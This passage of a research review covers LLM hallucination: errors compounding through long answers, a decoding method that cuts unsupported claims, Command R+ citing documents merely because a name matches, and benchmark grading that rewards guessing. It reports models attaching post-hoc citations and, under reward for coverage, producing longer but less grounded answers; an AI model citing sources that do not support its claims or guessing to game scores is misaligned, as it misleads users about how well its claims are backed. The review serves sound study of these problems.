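| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The hallucination rate rises between the start and end of an answer, and the relative rise is 11 times as large for the 32B model as for the 0.6B model. But the end of a typical 32B answer is far more reliable than the start of a 0.6B answer. In percentage points, the 4B model has the largest rise. Much of the trend in relative rises reflects the lower starting rates of larger models, since an extra 10 points doubles a rate of 10% but increases a rate of 60% by only a sixth.

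The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in deterioration with model size, comes from biographies and has the same problem. The share of unsupported claims rose by 5.8% in relative terms for Qwen3 1.7B and by 229.6% for the 32B model. But the smaller model had little room to get worse, because 90% of its claims were already unsupported at the start, compared with 14% of the larger model's.

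The results do support a narrower warning that readers who check the first few claims of a 32B model's answer and find them reliable shouldn't assume the last few are equally reliable.

It is less clear how far this applies to answers based on documents, because the models wrote all these answers from memory. A document might limit compounding by giving the model correct facts to return to, but the study didn't test this.

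### Disagreement with a stronger model

To investigate why errors continue, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one, usually from the same family. For every possible next token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = ln(the model's probability of x) − ln(the stronger model's probability of x)

The gap is the average of δ, weighted by the first model's probabilities. The spread is its variance, which measures how much δ differs from token to token. Together they account for the average squared disagreement:

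average of δ² = gap² + spread

Suppose a model gives "2006" and "2000" a probability of 50% each as the year of the Brisbane Broncos' last premiership. Here are two possible stronger models:

| Stronger model's probabilities | δ for "2006" | δ for "2000" | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for each year, 40% for other tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 90% for "2006", 10% for "2000" | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 1.21 |

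The gap is the same in both rows. In the first row, the stronger model gives both years the same probability. In the second, it favors one year and gives the other a low probability, but the choice between them is left to chance. Once the model has written "2000", every later token depends on it.

For Qwen3, the spread accounted for 31% of the average squared disagreement at 1.7B and 49% at 14B. Both the spread and the gap shrank as model size increased, but the gap shrank faster.

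The model's own uncertainty gives little warning of further errors. It spikes at the first unsupported claim but falls halfway back within one token, while the model's disagreement with the stronger model takes about three to five tokens to fall that far. Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, a common hallucination detection method that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Within a run of unsupported claims, its scores were 28% to 34% lower for the later claims than for the first, although there were nearly four times as many later claims.

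Chakrabarti then ran an experiment to see whether reducing the spread would prevent errors. The stronger model ran alongside the one writing the answer. Wherever it strongly favored a token that the other model underrated, a program adjusted the writing model's probabilities for a couple of tokens:

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(−λ(δ(x) − gap)² + νδ(x))

The first term in the exponent makes tokens less likely if their δ is far from the average, and λ controls how strongly. The program set ν to keep the gap unchanged. The model then continued its answer, and Claude checked the remaining claims.

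| Model | Unsupported claims, ordinary decoding | Unsupported claims, reduced spread | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 9% | 60% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 61% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54% | 22% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 12% | 74% |

The answers stayed about the same length, and the number of claims changed by no more than 10%, so the improvement didn't come from leaving content out. Trying to widen the spread gave no clear benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which supports Chakrabarti's explanation.

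But the reductions of 35% to 74% are an upper limit, because Chakrabarti tried several settings and reported the best one for each model after seeing the results. The Qwen3 and OLMo tests also used only about 20 answers per model. Most importantly, the method needs the stronger model at every step, and anyone who can run that model could have it write the answer instead.

A second experiment reduced the spread only between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented the second claim in 21% to 60% of cases. But Chakrabarti had selected cases where the second claim was unsupported, so drawing new text at the same point without reducing the spread would probably also have produced some supported claims. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reduced spread.

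### Citations that match a name

A citation should help readers catch an invented detail, but a model may attach one simply because a document contains the right words. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues tested this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere that is trained to answer from documents and cite them. The test had three steps:

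1. Ask a question, such as who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and supply five documents. The model answers "Carl Weathers" and cites some of them.
2. Add the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of another document, such as a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. Ask the question again and see whether the model cites the altered document for the same words.

The researchers discarded cases where the cited words didn't reappear in the second answer, which left 63% to 70% of the total.

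| Altered document | Cases | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 936 | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited the first time | 476 | 57% |
| Cited the first time for something else | 525 | 55% |

The 57% applies to deliberately altered documents, so it isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The result for relevant documents is also harder to interpret than the one for unrelated documents, because adding "Carl Weathers" to a passage already about *Rocky* comes closer to stating the answer.

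The test also doesn't show that the name came from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model cited the passage about Nixon alongside two of the original documents, so it could have taken the name from one of those two. The clearest finding is that the model can cite a document just because a name matches, even when the document contains nothing about the claim.

This is the same weakness as in the string test. Command R+ typically attached citations to very short spans of text, with a median of four tokens. In an answer about the largest penguin, for example, it cited a document for the single word "tallest". A reader has to work out that the full claim compares the emperor penguin with all other penguins.

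Citations can also miss the most important fact. When asked how long the character Gabby was in a coma in the novel *The Choice*, the model cited documents for the word "novel" and for the title, but not for "three months", which was the answer. A test that averages over the citations in this response could score it well without checking the one fact the user wanted.

A reader who opens the source and finds the right name may not check whether the source supports the rest of the sentence.

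### Grading that never penalizes an addition

Under the exact-match score, an extra sentence can add an expected string but can never remove one. Suppose an answer already contains two of three expected strings. The model could add a sentence with a 20% chance of containing the third string and a 60% chance of being unsupported. The expected gain is

0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.07

The chance that the sentence is unsupported doesn't affect the calculation. If the test deducted 0.2 for an unsupported sentence, the expected deduction would be 0.12, and it would be better to leave the sentence out.

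Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that mark each answer right or wrong. If a model declines to answer, it scores 0. If it guesses, it has some chance of scoring 1, so guessing is always at least as good. They note that this kind of grading also gives no credit for leaving out doubtful details. If a wrong answer instead costs L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is greater than

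L ÷ (1 + L)

The chance has to be over 50% with a penalty of 1 point and over 75% with a penalty of 3 points.

Developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and models, so scoring rules can influence how models behave. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answers almost every question, but more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

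Another experiment tested whether scoring would discourage developers from adopting a simple safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. For GPT-5, this lowered the share of correct answers from 49% to 42%, but judging by the published scores, it also cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would still give GPT-5 a lower score with the safeguard.

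One proposed solution is to state the scoring rule in the question, including any penalty for errors. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, versions of the safeguard improved the scores of all four models tested at every penalty level, including zero.

This evidence comes from short questions with one answer. In a long answer, a model can also leave out one doubtful detail and keep the rest, so a test would have to grade each claim and decide how much to penalize omissions. Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models under different scoring rules, so their experiment doesn't show that current grading caused the hallucinations.

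Chakrabarti objects that explanations based on missing knowledge and grading don't predict that one error will lead to another, or that this effect will grow with model size. But those explanations can be right even if errors also lead to more errors. A model trained to guess could give a false birthplace, which could then lead it to generate false details about the person's childhood.

The most direct evidence that rewards affect long answers comes from training experiments by Wang, Yang and colleagues. When they rewarded models only for covering the expected points, the models' answers became longer but less well grounded.
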